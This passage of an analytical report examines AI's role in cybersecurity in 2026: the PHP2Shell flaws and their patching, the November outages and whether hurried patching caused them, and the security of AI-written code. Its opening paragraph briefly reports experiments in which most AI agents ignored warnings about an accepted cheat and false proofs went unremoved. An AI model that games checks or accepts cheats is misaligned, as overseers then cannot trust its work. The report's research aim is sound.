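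A correction also has to come in time, and from an agent that can act on it. In Vaid's table, 82% of agents ignored a warning once the system had accepted the cheat. According to tbreak, about 24% of the agents in the DeepMind experiment audited the false proofs, warned others or complained, but they had no tools to remove a proof from the library. An ordering agent that suspects a child's dose is too high would have the same problem if it could comment on the record but not hold the order.

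## Whether flaws are exploited faster than they are repaired

AI gives attackers an advantage only if they get faster at exploiting flaws than organisations get at installing fixes. The best-documented test so far came in October 2026 and involved two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that web servers use to build pages.

### Two old flaws in PHP

PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose server language is known, according to Poireault's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (2026). Many of their owners use PHP only because they chose WordPress or Drupal, two popular programs for running websites that depend on it. Governments commonly use both programs, according to ABC News' *What to know about the AI-detected security hole* (2026). The two PHP flaws known together as PHP2Shell had been in the language for more than a decade and could let an outsider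 run commands on a web server without a password.

PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an outside security audit in 2024. As Greig reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (2026), they considered several repairs, but feared that these would break existing websites, give attackers a new way to overload servers, or require changes to many third-party add-ons. Nobody knew how to take over a server with the flaw, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit behind the language, later called the delay "a structural failure" and blamed a lack of resources and the way its security team made decisions. The project has only one full-time employee, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding*.

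In August 2026 the security company Calif was using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to audit PHP's code, with funding from OpenAI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* reports that researchers using AI took two weeks to turn the old flaw into working exploits. Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found both flaws some weeks later. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that Wiz used OpenAI's model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

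OpenAI wrote that, to its knowledge, AI found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but human auditors had already found one of the flaws. In that case, AI added a way to exploit it, which turned a tedious design problem into an emergency. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports a similar explanation from Wiz, that the flaws lasted so long because exploiting them took complex technical work, which AI helped researchers do.

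Calif makes a more modest claim for AI. It used only models that anyone can buy, and it thinks that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the choice of model. This is only partly reassuring, because some attackers also know that history.

### Ten weeks of private repair

Calif reported the problem on 11 August, and the foundation released patches on 21 October, 71 days later. During that time OpenAI led a coalition of software maintainers, researchers and security companies, described in its *Patch the Planet*. PHP's developers led work on the fixes, while Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped with research and prepared protections. Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026) explains that the coalition planned to give the patches to the largest web hosts before their public release, since a published patch shows attackers where to look.

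The head start was valuable. If a criminal had found the same flaw on 11 August and also needed two weeks to build an exploit, they could have attacked websites for 57 days before a patch existed, even if PHP's developers had started work at once with the same help. Wiz's discovery shows that a second team could find the flaws within weeks of the first, which suggests that this was a real possibility.

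The flaws stayed secret until the last few days. On 17 October, one of the decoy servers that Amazon runs to study attackers recorded an attempt to use them. Amazon does not know how the attacker learned of them. On 20 October, a user of the forum Hacker News posted some details, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working. The foundation announced the flaws a day early, while it was still packaging the patches. It says Chainguard, a software company with advance access, published the fix before the agreed time, so attackers could study it while most users were still waiting for it. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about this.

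Attackers reacted within minutes of the release. According to Poireault, Cloudflare's network received only thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement. The count reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, passed 100,000 in the first two hours, and was in the millions by the next day.

If the method Amazon saw on 17 October worked, the exposure window opened four days before the patch, and website owners could not have prevented those four days of exposure. A website that updated on the day of the release would have been exposed for four days, and one that took a week would have been exposed for eleven.

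### Governments switch off their own websites

The FBI advised organisations to take their websites offline if they could not update them immediately, and the British and EU cyber agencies gave similar advice. Public bodies in France, the Netherlands and Finland took websites offline, and Britain warned that some limited services might be unavailable. *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Japanese banks and airlines also suspended services. Scribner mentions dozens of sites and Greig mentions hundreds, so the total is uncertain.

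Some sites stayed down after the patches came out. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) explains that different programs needed different patches, some organisations were still waiting for theirs, and staff had to test the patches. Finland's government website came back with some of its content missing. But the British government said no large public-facing critical service was affected, and the Japanese government said it had no reports of damage from attacks.

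Defenders therefore deliberately caused most of the known disruption in those first two days. The websites went down together because they shared PHP, so this was a common-mode failure rather than a cascade. AI's role was to add pressure for a repair. The records show that AI-assisted work revealed the danger and that the foundation made repair its top priority from that day. A slower change would probably have gone better, because without the leak more organisations could have installed the patch without first shutting down. Much of the blame for the rush belongs to the leak, which was a human act.

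### What attackers achieved

On 21 October the US cyber agency CISA said it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws. By the next day the German agency, the BSI, had seen attacks, but none had succeeded, and its vice-president said the agency had expected attackers to move much faster. Matt Suiche, a researcher at the security startup Tolmo, said his team had built an exploit in less than a day. But an exploit that works in a laboratory may fail on most real servers because their settings differ.

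Evidence of successful attacks came a few days later, when Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, saw attackers take control of unpatched decoy servers. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports 35 successes, but Karimi had set up the decoys in a way that made attacks easier. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, reports that the security company Palo Alto Networks withdrew its claim that attackers had used the flaws against a European government agency. The company could not confirm how the attackers had got in. On 26 October CISA added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are using, and gave federal agencies until 29 October to deal with them.

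*Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes the most serious known case. The security company Dream recovered logs from an attacker, probably Chinese, who had listed about 19,000 firewalls (devices that filter a network's traffic) and narrowed the list to 240. The attacker broke into 24 of them, mostly on 23 and 24 October. On 22 of those, the attacker only left a hidden way back in. The other two appeared to belong to a network with links to the US government, where the attacker took passwords and private keys. Full control required a second flaw, in the Linux operating system.

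Dream found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had used the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. This is good evidence that the attacker worked with AI, but weaker evidence that the attack succeeded because of it, since the exploit was custom-made for one type of firewall and the operation showed a lot of skill and preparation.

The 24 firewalls also show that a quiet month can be misleading, because a company may not notice a hidden entrance in its firewall until someone uses it. Still, the mass break-ins that many experts had predicted did not happen in October. Whittaker, who had expected them, credits patches distributed in advance and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit. The security company Trail of Bits has built an exploit that its chief executive describes as good enough for ordinary servers under normal load. The company has not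 released it, but someone else may build another.

### Machines that the patch does not reach

The foundation's patches cover only PHP 8.2 and later. VirusTotal, a service that checks files and websites for threats, found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them (15%) ran versions too old to receive the patches. Only 85,000 addresses ran the latest release available before the emergency. Servers don't have to reveal their PHP version, so the real numbers are probably higher. Forlini (2026), in *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability*, reports Palo Alto Networks' much larger estimate of 22.6 million potentially vulnerable installations. Talos estimates that about half of vulnerable systems may never get a patch.

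PHP is also inside products whose owners may not know it is there. Five days after the patches came out, Cisco had identified several affected products and was still investigating others, while Oracle had just added a backup program to its own list. A hospital with one of these products has to wait for the manufacturer to adapt the foundation's patch before it can begin its own testing. Justin Timothy of the security company GuidePoint told Alspach that large organisations patch immediately, and that small and medium-sized businesses without a security budget would suffer most.

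The first repair did not fully solve the problem. On 23 November, Arghire (2026) reported in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* another flaw in PHP that could lead to the same kind of attack. Human developers under pressure can leave gaps in a repair, as the AI models that Mierczuk and colleagues tested did.

### How fast attackers and defenders work

PHP is an unusually prominent case, but broader figures from before this year's surge show that attackers were already getting faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between a patch and the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix known flaws in firewalls and similar devices, and fully fixed only 54% of them within the year. The two figures don't describe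 the same flaws, but the gap is large enough to suggest that repairs lag well behind attacks.

The number of flaws has also risen. The public catalogue of software flaws grew by about 40,000 in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025, and by Talos's count the number of new flaws then doubled within a year. VulnCheck estimates that attackers use about 1.4% of published flaws, so a hospital could delay repairing most flaws if it knew which ones attackers would use.

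Software flaws are also only one way to break in. In Verizon's 2025 report, attackers got in through a flaw, often an old one, in 20% of breaches, and through stolen passwords in slightly more. If AI doubled the number of break-ins through flaws and changed nothing else, total breaches would rise by a fifth. Flaws may account for a larger share now, because the report covers a period that ended in 2024. AI can also help criminals steal passwords.

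Anthropic's work with Claude Mythos Preview suggests that the slowest step often comes before any customer has a patch to install. Five months into Project Glasswing, only about 9% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn had a confirmed repair. Repairing two flaws in PHP took ten weeks, even with help from some of the largest technology companies. A volunteer who maintains a small program alone could easily take longer to repair one flaw.

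In response, OpenAI has tried to take over some of the work between finding a flaw and fixing it. In its Patch the Planet programme, security engineers check AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help to write and test the patches, according to OpenAI. The company has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its security tools for defenders who lack money. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan that OpenAI drew from the PHP case. Under the plan, maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. These measures should produce more good patches, but they will not get those patches installed.

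### The autumn rise in AI-assisted attacks

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The centre found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but otherwise not new, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

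This is some of the better evidence in defenders' favour, but it is less reassuring for organisations that are short of staff. Good practice includes installing patches promptly, and a council may know it should update its servers within a week but have nobody to do it. Learning that an update would have stopped the attack does little to help that council.

Japan has the clearest numbers. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. The PHP flaws cannot explain the increase, because the count ended the day before Amazon recorded the first known attempt to exploit them.

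An eightfold rise is unlikely to be chance. But the regulator counted reports, which may arrive weeks after a break-in, and a single attack on a shared supplier could lead dozens of its customers to file one each. The link to AI is less certain than the rise. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but that is a judgement about their cause, and criminals could have produced the same count by hiring more people.

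On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The warning supports the British finding that attackers are making serious use of AI, but it does not measure how much more damage they do with it.

To measure AI's share, investigators would need the attackers' own logs and tools, like those Dream had, from a representative sample of break-ins. They would also need to judge whether the same people could have done the same thing without AI. Without it, attackers probably couldn't run a campaign against hundreds of organisations at once, like the one that hit 395 in August, or at least not as quickly. They may well not need AI to break in with a stolen password. AI has probably contributed to the autumn's rise in attacks, but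 the evidence so far doesn't show whether it accounts for most of the rise.

### When fixes arrive faster than staff can install them

Even if attackers got no faster, an organisation could become more exposed every week if fixes arrived faster than its staff could install them. If a hospital group received 120 urgent fixes a week, for example, and its staff could test and install 100, the backlog would grow by 20 a week and reach 200 after ten weeks. If staff worked through the fixes in order of arrival, a new one would then wait two weeks before anyone started on it. After a year, the backlog would be 1,040 and the wait more than ten weeks.

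Triage means sorting the fixes by danger and installing the worst first. Suppose that 12 of each week's 120 fixes repair flaws that attackers will soon use, which makes 120 dangerous flaws over ten weeks. VulnCheck's 1.4% would suggest only one or two a week, but the share is presumably higher among fixes that staff have already called urgent. The table shows the total number of weeks that the dangerous flaws wait because of the backlog.

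| How staff order the work | Backlog after ten weeks | Wait for a dangerous fix in week ten | Total added exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order of arrival | 200 | 2 weeks | 120 flaw-weeks |
| Dangerous fixes first, and staff recognise all of them | 200 | None | 0 |
| Dangerous fixes first, but staff recognise only nine in twelve | 200 | None for nine, 2.2 weeks for three | 33 flaw-weeks |

Triage changes which flaws are in the backlog, but not how many. Even if staff misjudge a quarter of the dangerous flaws, triage removes almost three quarters of the added exposure. The three misjudged flaws are repaired slightly later than they would have been without triage, because the other nine are repaired first.

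To stop the backlog growing, staff have to install more fixes or decide that some are not urgent. The PHP Foundation made such a decision in October, when it learned of a third flaw related to PHP2Shell. *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the foundation left the repair for a routine release because an attacker could use the flaw only with "a very unlikely combination" of settings. If the hospital group could decide that 20 of its 120 fixes each week were not urgent, its backlog would stay level.

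Fixes often come in bundles, so patching takes less work than the number of flaws suggests. One new version of Firefox carried 271 repairs, and a hospital had to test and install it only once. Most of Microsoft's monthly fixes also arrive together. The number of separate updates is a better guide to the work, though a bigger bundle contains more changes that might break something, and hurried patching can itself cause outages.

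A more serious weakness of triage is that a postponed flaw can become dangerous, as the history of PHP2Shell shows. In 2024 PHP's developers knew of a flaw that had no known use and would take a lot of work to repair, so they worked on other things. That was roughly in line with triage, and it was defensible until AI helped someone find a use for the flaw. If AI did the same for one in fifty of the 200 flaws the hospital group has put off fixing, four would become dangerous at once. Attackers can also combine flaws that look tolerable separately, as the firewall attacker did with PHP and Linux. Defenders therefore have to sort the backlog again whenever AI models improve, and ideally use those models to do it.

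### Attackers' gains and defenders' gains

The evidence suggests that attackers exploit flaws faster than organisations repair them. Attackers can try a newly published flaw on a vast number of machines within hours, and in PHP's case someone tried before the patch existed. Most organisations cannot test and install a patch that quickly, even with better discipline. AI seems likely to speed up attacks more than repairs, because building an exploit is mostly technical work, while repair also involves waiting for suppliers and choosing a time when hospital wards can manage without a system.

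Defenders have a better record on outcomes. The PHP coalition had ten weeks' notice of a flaw that could have affected much of the web. Many experts had expected thousands of break-ins, but only a few had been confirmed by the end of October. Large web hosts repaired their servers early, and each host protected many customers who did nothing themselves. Defenders who control the machines can repair many at once, which partly offsets the attacker's advantage of needing only one flaw.

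One success with PHP does not show that defenders will usually fix flaws before attackers exploit them. OpenAI could assemble a coalition because nearly everyone depends on PHP, but nobody could do that for each of the thousands of flaws that AI now finds. The next flaw may be easier to exploit, or criminals may find it first. Machines that never get the PHP patch will also stay vulnerable to anyone who later builds a reliable exploit. It seems most likely that AI is making well-run systems safer and neglected ones more dangerous, and many hospitals and public offices have both.

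In December, security professionals were still arguing about whether the response to PHP2Shell had been excessive. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) described the question as "real emergency or mass hysteria". The small number of break-ins does not settle it, because if a council took its website down for a day and nobody broke in, the shutdown may have been unnecessary or may have prevented a break-in. The fairest comparison would be with similar websites that stayed online without the patch, but their owners have little reason to disclose what happened.

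## What caused the outages of November 2026

Between 12 and 17 November 2026, computer failures disrupted Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, several large banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. These failures are the best test so far of whether AI has begun to cause large cascades, because officials linked several of them to AI and some operators have since explained what went wrong. The evidence available by early December suggests that the failures were separate. The two largest, at Microsoft and in air traffic control, had ordinary technical causes. Hurried patching of flaws that AI had found probably contributed to the failures at some banks and at the NSA.

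Officials made most of the claims about AI. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, blamed the NSA's outage on patching, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the outages at the NSA and the banks. Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, suggested that AI systems that can write and change code could be contributing, according to Walker. *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages* (Betz, 2026) reports that the bank's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, also blamed AI-related patching.

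The table lists these claims beside the operators' own explanations. Most of its figures for users and flights come from *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026).

| Outage | What failed, and for how long | Who it affected | Operator's stated cause | Claim that AI was involved | Role of AI that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12–13 November | Mainly email, for 23 hours 50 minutes | About 450 million email users | A hidden defect in a network fix, exposed by rerouted traffic and low capacity | Clayton blamed patching for the week's outages in general; Microsoft said AI was not the source | Casualty (Copilot and Claude) |
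| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Aircraft communications and radar data; flights grounded for over four hours | Passengers on more than 12,000 cancelled flights | A new router on a flawed fibre line | Mullin's general suggestion | None shown |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Apps that pilots use, for 30 minutes | Fewer than 150 flights | A technology problem | Mullin's general suggestion | Unknown |
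| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Payments; length unclear | Its customers and people sending them money | A software bug | Warner's office and Moynihan blamed patches | Possibly pressure |
| Bank of America and Wells Fargo, same week | Banking services; length unclear | Their customers | AI-related patching (Bank of America) | Warner's office and Moynihan blamed patches | Probably pressure at Bank of America |
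| Apple, 17 November | Apple Music, App Store and AppleCare; length unclear | Users of those services | An internal update | Clayton's general claim | Unknown |
| Marriott, 17 November | Sign-ins on its website and app; length unclear | Hotel customers | A technical issue | Clayton's general claim | Unknown |
| NSA, 17 November | Its internal network for classified information; length undisclosed | Agency staff | Went offline during scheduled maintenance | Clayton and Warner's office blamed patches | Probably pressure |

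### How Microsoft's email went down

Reports give different dates for the start of the Microsoft outage. Grantham-Philips and colleagues give 11 November, but Microsoft's final incident report (2026) gives 12 November. 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of that report, says the outage lasted from 16:20 UTC to 16:10 UTC the next day. Redmond's *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (2026) notes that Microsoft's status record also showed a start at 10:05 on 12 November, apparently by mistake. The 11 November date may come from the build-up to the outage, since two of the conditions behind it arose that day in the United States.

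The outages trace back to a fix that Microsoft started to install in July on its gateways, the servers that pass traffic between customers and services such as Exchange Online, its email system. The fix contained a defect that could make a server use up its resources and stop responding under certain loads. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Traces Outlook Outage to Gateway Fix and Teams Routing Shift* (2026), the defect caused no trouble for more than three months.

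About 15 hours before the outage, Microsoft moved traffic from Teams, its chat and meetings program, onto the gateways that Exchange Online used. Nearly 14% of gateway capacity was already unavailable. Microsoft attributed this to a separate issue the day before in its preliminary report and to planned maintenance in its final report. Grantham-Philips and colleagues mention a failed server upgrade, which would be consistent with both explanations. When North American traffic reached its daily peak, the defect took effect and servers began to stop.

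The failure then spread in the kind of cascade that the engineer Liz Fong-Jones compared to a junction with a broken traffic light. Microsoft's software moved traffic from the stopped servers to working ones, and overloaded some of those too. At the worst point, more than four in five gateway servers were unresponsive. If all the traffic had stayed on the gateways, the remaining servers would have had to carry over five times their usual load. Endicott (2026) adds in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system meant to contain such failures did not work.

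The same mechanism slowed the recovery. Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna said that servers returning to service "were immediately overwhelmed by waiting traffic" (ABC News, *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage*, 2026). Engineers eventually restored an older version of the gateway software and restarted the servers in groups.

The outage closely resembles what Perrow called a normal accident. Microsoft says that the defect did no harm for three months, until it coincided with lost capacity, rerouted traffic and the daily peak. Without the defect, it says, even those three conditions together would have been harmless. Microsoft had tested the fix, but its tests did not reproduce the mix of traffic and hardware that set off the failure. The failure affected newer machines with more processor cores more than old ones.

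Microsoft said that the outage was not caused by "AI / agents". The company sells AI agents, and Lamanna runs the division responsible for them, so it has a reason to say this. But its account is detailed, and each step follows from the last without AI. Microsoft also said the extra load during the failure came from rerouting, not from an overall increase in traffic. Its account therefore doesn't support the worry, which London cybersecurity professor Raj Rajarajan raised with Grantham-Philips and colleagues, that AI services will demand more computing than today's infrastructure can supply.

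Microsoft has not said what the July fix was for. If it repaired a security flaw that AI had found, AI would have contributed to the outage by prompting the change. Even then, haste would be a weak explanation for a defect that lasted through three months of real use.

### Where the Microsoft outage spread

The failure reached 74 countries, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026). Much of what is known about its effects comes from notices organisations posted at the time, which ABC News collected in *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities* (2026). City employees in Austin, Texas, could not send or receive email. New York's emergency managers warned residents that they might have trouble reaching city agencies or using some online services. The UK's Supreme Court stopped receiving email, and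 Cambridge University lost access to calendars and shared files as well as email.

Hospitals reported milder effects. Unity Health Toronto, a hospital network, lost some of its email but said patient care was unaffected. Britain's National Health Service called the effect disruptive and said staff were working to keep critical services and appointments going. These statements are better evidence of what kept running than of what went wrong, because organisations have little reason to announce harm during an outage and a lost referral may go unnoticed for weeks.

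Several services kept running. Baltimore said its city services were operating normally despite delayed email. The Supreme Court's online portal and contact forms still worked, so lawyers had another way to reach it. Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage. Microsoft engineers could move Teams, the file services and the Office programs to other gateways, but Exchange Online was too large to move.

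The outage therefore affected a very large number of Microsoft's customers but had fairly limited effects beyond them. Austin and the Supreme Court lost their email at the same time because they shared a supplier. This was a common-mode failure among Microsoft's customers, although a cascade inside Microsoft had caused it. Most of the reported effects went no more than one step beyond those customers, for example to a New Yorker waiting for an answer from a city office. Email's tolerance of delay probably limited the disruption. Microsoft delivered the queued messages afterwards, whereas a prescribing system that stopped for a day could not catch up so easily.

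Microsoft's final report lists its AI assistant, Copilot, among the services affected by the outage. Anthropic said the outage had affected some services involving Claude, and it reported signs of recovery the next day. An office that used Copilot and kept Claude as a backup could have had trouble with both, as some users of ChatGPT and Claude did during the Cloudflare outage a year earlier. ABC News mentions no harm from the loss of either assistant, which suggests that losing them did not make the damage worse.

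### A router in Arkansas

On 13 November, the day after Microsoft's outage began, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped planes from taking off anywhere in the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide halt in 25 years. The agency first attributed the halt to "extraordinary circumstances", according to *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026). Soon afterwards, *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (King, 2026) reported that badly configured new equipment had sent older, slower systems across the country more data than they could handle.

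Two accounts from 1 December add detail. AP's *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic* (2026) reports that the head of the FAA told Congress the trouble came from installing a new router on a flawed fibre-optic line. AP's *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) reports a contractor's statement that incompatible routers had flooded the network with messages. Focal News' *FAA Chief* (2026) combines the two, describing a misconfigured router on a flawed line that exposed a dormant weakness in the network. The accounts stress different faults, which matters for deciding who should pay, but none of them involves AI.

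This was also a cascade, since messages from one router disabled equipment far from Arkansas. The grounding was a deliberate response, and the four-hour stop led to more than 12,000 cancellations, at least partly because planes and crews were in the wrong cities when flights resumed.

Mullin's comments fit this case better than any other. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes him saying that people were putting "new technology" on top of "really old computer systems", which describes the router well. But the case doesn't support his suggestion a day earlier about AI that writes code, for which he seems to have offered no evidence.

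United's failure three days later affected fewer than 150 flights, though Tangermann describes the delays and cancellations as "countless". The airline cited only a technology problem, and the main reason to connect it with the FAA's failure is that both affected air travel.

### The bank outages

JPMorgan said that a software bug had affected its internal hardware systems and delayed transactions. Warner's office linked the banking outages to botched patches. Both explanations could be true, because a botched patch can introduce a bug. JPMorgan has not said whether a patch introduced the bug or, if one did, whether AI had found the flaw that the patch was meant to fix.

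Several reports that appear to back Warner's office are less independent than they look. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes a Washington Sun story, which relied on three sources for its account of what bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Tangermann and Stanciuc, 2026) covers the same claim, which Forlini also cites. In Tangermann's headline, the banks and the NSA admit that AI caused the outages. The story describes organisations installing too many patches at once, so a more accurate headline would have blamed the patching.

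Moynihan's statement on 24 November is better evidence because he runs one of the banks and spoke on the record. He may also have preferred this explanation, since an outage caused by protecting customers makes a bank look more responsible than one caused by carelessness. But Bank of America had already disclosed the patching effort in October, when it said it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. Pressure from AI therefore probably contributed to Bank of America's outage. Moynihan's statement is weaker evidence about JPMorgan, whose systems he does not run.

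### The NSA's network

The NSA said that its internal network went offline "during scheduled routine maintenance". Clayton told Fox News that patching after October's alert about serious flaws in PHP, which AI had helped to find, had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. Both statements can be true, because organisations often install patches during scheduled maintenance, when staff expect to restart machines anyway. A restart can reveal an old fault that nobody noticed while the machine was running.

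Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, so he was in a good position to know. But the outage came almost four weeks after the PHP patches were released, and the NSA described the work as routine. Both suggest a planned change rather than a rushed one. AI may well have created the need for the patch without forcing anyone to hurry.

Deutscher reports that Clayton also attributed the wider run of outages to companies patching "on much larger scale" than before, which seems to go beyond his evidence. That explanation does not fit the FAA's router problem, and it fits Microsoft's outage only loosely, because the defect came in a fix.

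Apple blamed an internal update, which could have been a security patch or a new feature. AI also helped find a serious flaw in the programming language Java, which led to urgent patching that week. But US authorities did not tell organisations to install the patch until 17 November, too late to explain the earlier outages.

### How hurried repair causes outages

The expected number of failures from patching is the number of patches multiplied by the chance that each one breaks something. A bank that installs 200 patches a month, each with a 0.5% chance of causing a failure, should expect one failure a month. If both figures double, to 400 patches and a 1% chance, it should expect four.

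Both might double together because a bank's staff have limited hours for testing, so more patches mean less time to test each one. Suppose 2% of patches would break something if untested, each hour of testing halves the chance that a fault gets through, and the bank has 400 hours a month for testing.

| Patches a month | Testing time for each | Chance that each breaks something | Expected failures a month |
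|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 hours | 0.5% | 1 |
| 400 | 1 hour | 1% | 4 |
| 800 | 30 minutes | 1.4% | 11 |
| 400, with a third more staff | 1 hour 20 minutes | 0.8% | 3 |

Only the number of patches doubles between the first two rows, yet failures still quadruple. The next doubling has a smaller effect, because an untested patch cannot be worse than the original 2%. The last row shows what happens if the bank increases its testing staff by a third, which is about what 1,000 contractors added to Bank of America's 3,000 staff. It helps, but the bank still has about three times as many failures as before. (The percentages are invented, and most of these failures would be too small for customers to notice.)

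The table treats each patch separately, but patches can interfere with one another. Ten patches installed on the same night form 45 pairs, and twenty form 190, so the number of possible clashes also roughly quadruples. Finding the patch that caused a failure takes longer, too, when twenty have been installed. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that an AI tool can find a flaw in seconds without identifying what else the repair will break, and that the person who approves the patch doesn't see that either.

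DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports similar warnings from former security officials. David Woods, an engineering professor at Ohio State University, told Walker that organisations under pressure to work faster and more cheaply are cutting the checks and stress tests that would catch such problems. But more time would not prevent every failure, as Microsoft's three quiet months show, because some faults appear only under conditions that nobody thought to test.

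If many organisations receive the same urgent fixes, all of them are more likely to fail during the same few weeks. Their outages can then cluster and could look like a single event, even though none of them caused another.

### One cascade or several failures

The November outages were separate failures. Microsoft's began with a defect from July, the FAA's began with a router in Arkansas, and there is no known link between them. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the outages were connected, and it ruled out cyberattacks as their cause. A breach of an unclassified CIA system became public on 24 November, but nothing ties it to the outages.

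Several major outages can occur in the same week by chance. Walker reports that Downdetector, a site where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million reports from the US in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But the previous 30 days contained only three major outages, compared with a typical five. If major outages happen at random at an average rate of five every 30 days, about one week in nine will have three or more, which is around six weeks a year without any common cause.

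The same figures put a rough limit on how much damage AI-driven patching can have done. If it had doubled the usual rate of major outages to ten every 30 days, there would be only about a 1% chance of seeing three or fewer. A 50% increase is harder to rule out, because the chance would still be about 6%. Downdetector also relies on reports from the public, so it would miss the failure of a classified network and probably most of the small failures that hurried patching causes inside a bank.

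A few of the failures most likely resulted from a shared pressure, while the rest just happened in the same week. Bank of America and the NSA probably belong in the first group, and JPMorgan might. The FAA belongs in the second, as does Microsoft unless its July fix turns out to have been an urgent response to AI. The public explanations for the United, Apple and Marriott failures give too little detail to place them in either group. The banks' and the NSA's change records could settle their cases by showing which patch staff had installed, which flaw it repaired and when they had originally planned to install it.

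## How AI-written code and shared tools spread flaws in software

A bad update can break the computer that installs it, or carry a flaw or an attacker's code into every product that contains the updated program. Programmers build most software from packages, which are bundles of code that anyone can reuse. They download these from public indexes such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). Packages are part of a product's software supply chain, the outside code, tools, models and services that its makers use to build and run it.

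### How one package reaches thousands of products

LiteLLM is a free package that connects other software to more than 100 AI models. The company behind a hospital's note-taking tool might use it without having chosen it, because another package needs it. Each time the company rebuilds its tool, an automatic process downloads the packages again, usually in their newest versions unless the company has "pinned" them to exact ones. FutureSearch counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM. When attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM in March 2026, 88% of the packages that depended on it would have accepted them.

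Unintentional errors spread the same way. According to LiteLLM (2026), a change in two July releases stopped a cost-saving feature from working for some users of Anthropic's coding tool. The AI's answers were still correct, but daily spending doubled or tripled for the teams that reported the problem.

These problems can occur without AI, but AI adds to them. Programmers can now produce more code than anyone has time to read, and some let coding agents change live systems directly. AI tools also tend to have credentials for many other services, because an assistant needs access to a company's email or files to be of much use.

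### How secure AI-written code is

Estimates of how often AI-written code contains security flaws vary widely, mainly because studies test different tasks and count different things. The table includes older results collected in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026), *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026). The last three rows come from newer studies.

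| Code examined | Result | Compared with people? |
|---|---|---|
| 7,703 public files attributed to AI tools | 12.1% of the files had a detectable flaw | No |
| GitHub Copilot's suggestions where security mattered | About 40% vulnerable | No |
| Code samples from a range of AI models | 45% failed security tests | No |
| C code from nine models | At least 62% vulnerable | No |
| Automation scripts from ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini | Every script had exploitable flaws | No |
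| Changes to real projects, written almost entirely by agents | Flaws at 3.8 times the human-only rate | Yes |
| Linux utility programs written by AI agents | Usually as reliable as the human versions, often more so | Yes |

The first five results don't include a flaw rate for human-written code, so they can't show whether AI has made software less secure. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) notes that studies based on standard tests typically lack this comparison.

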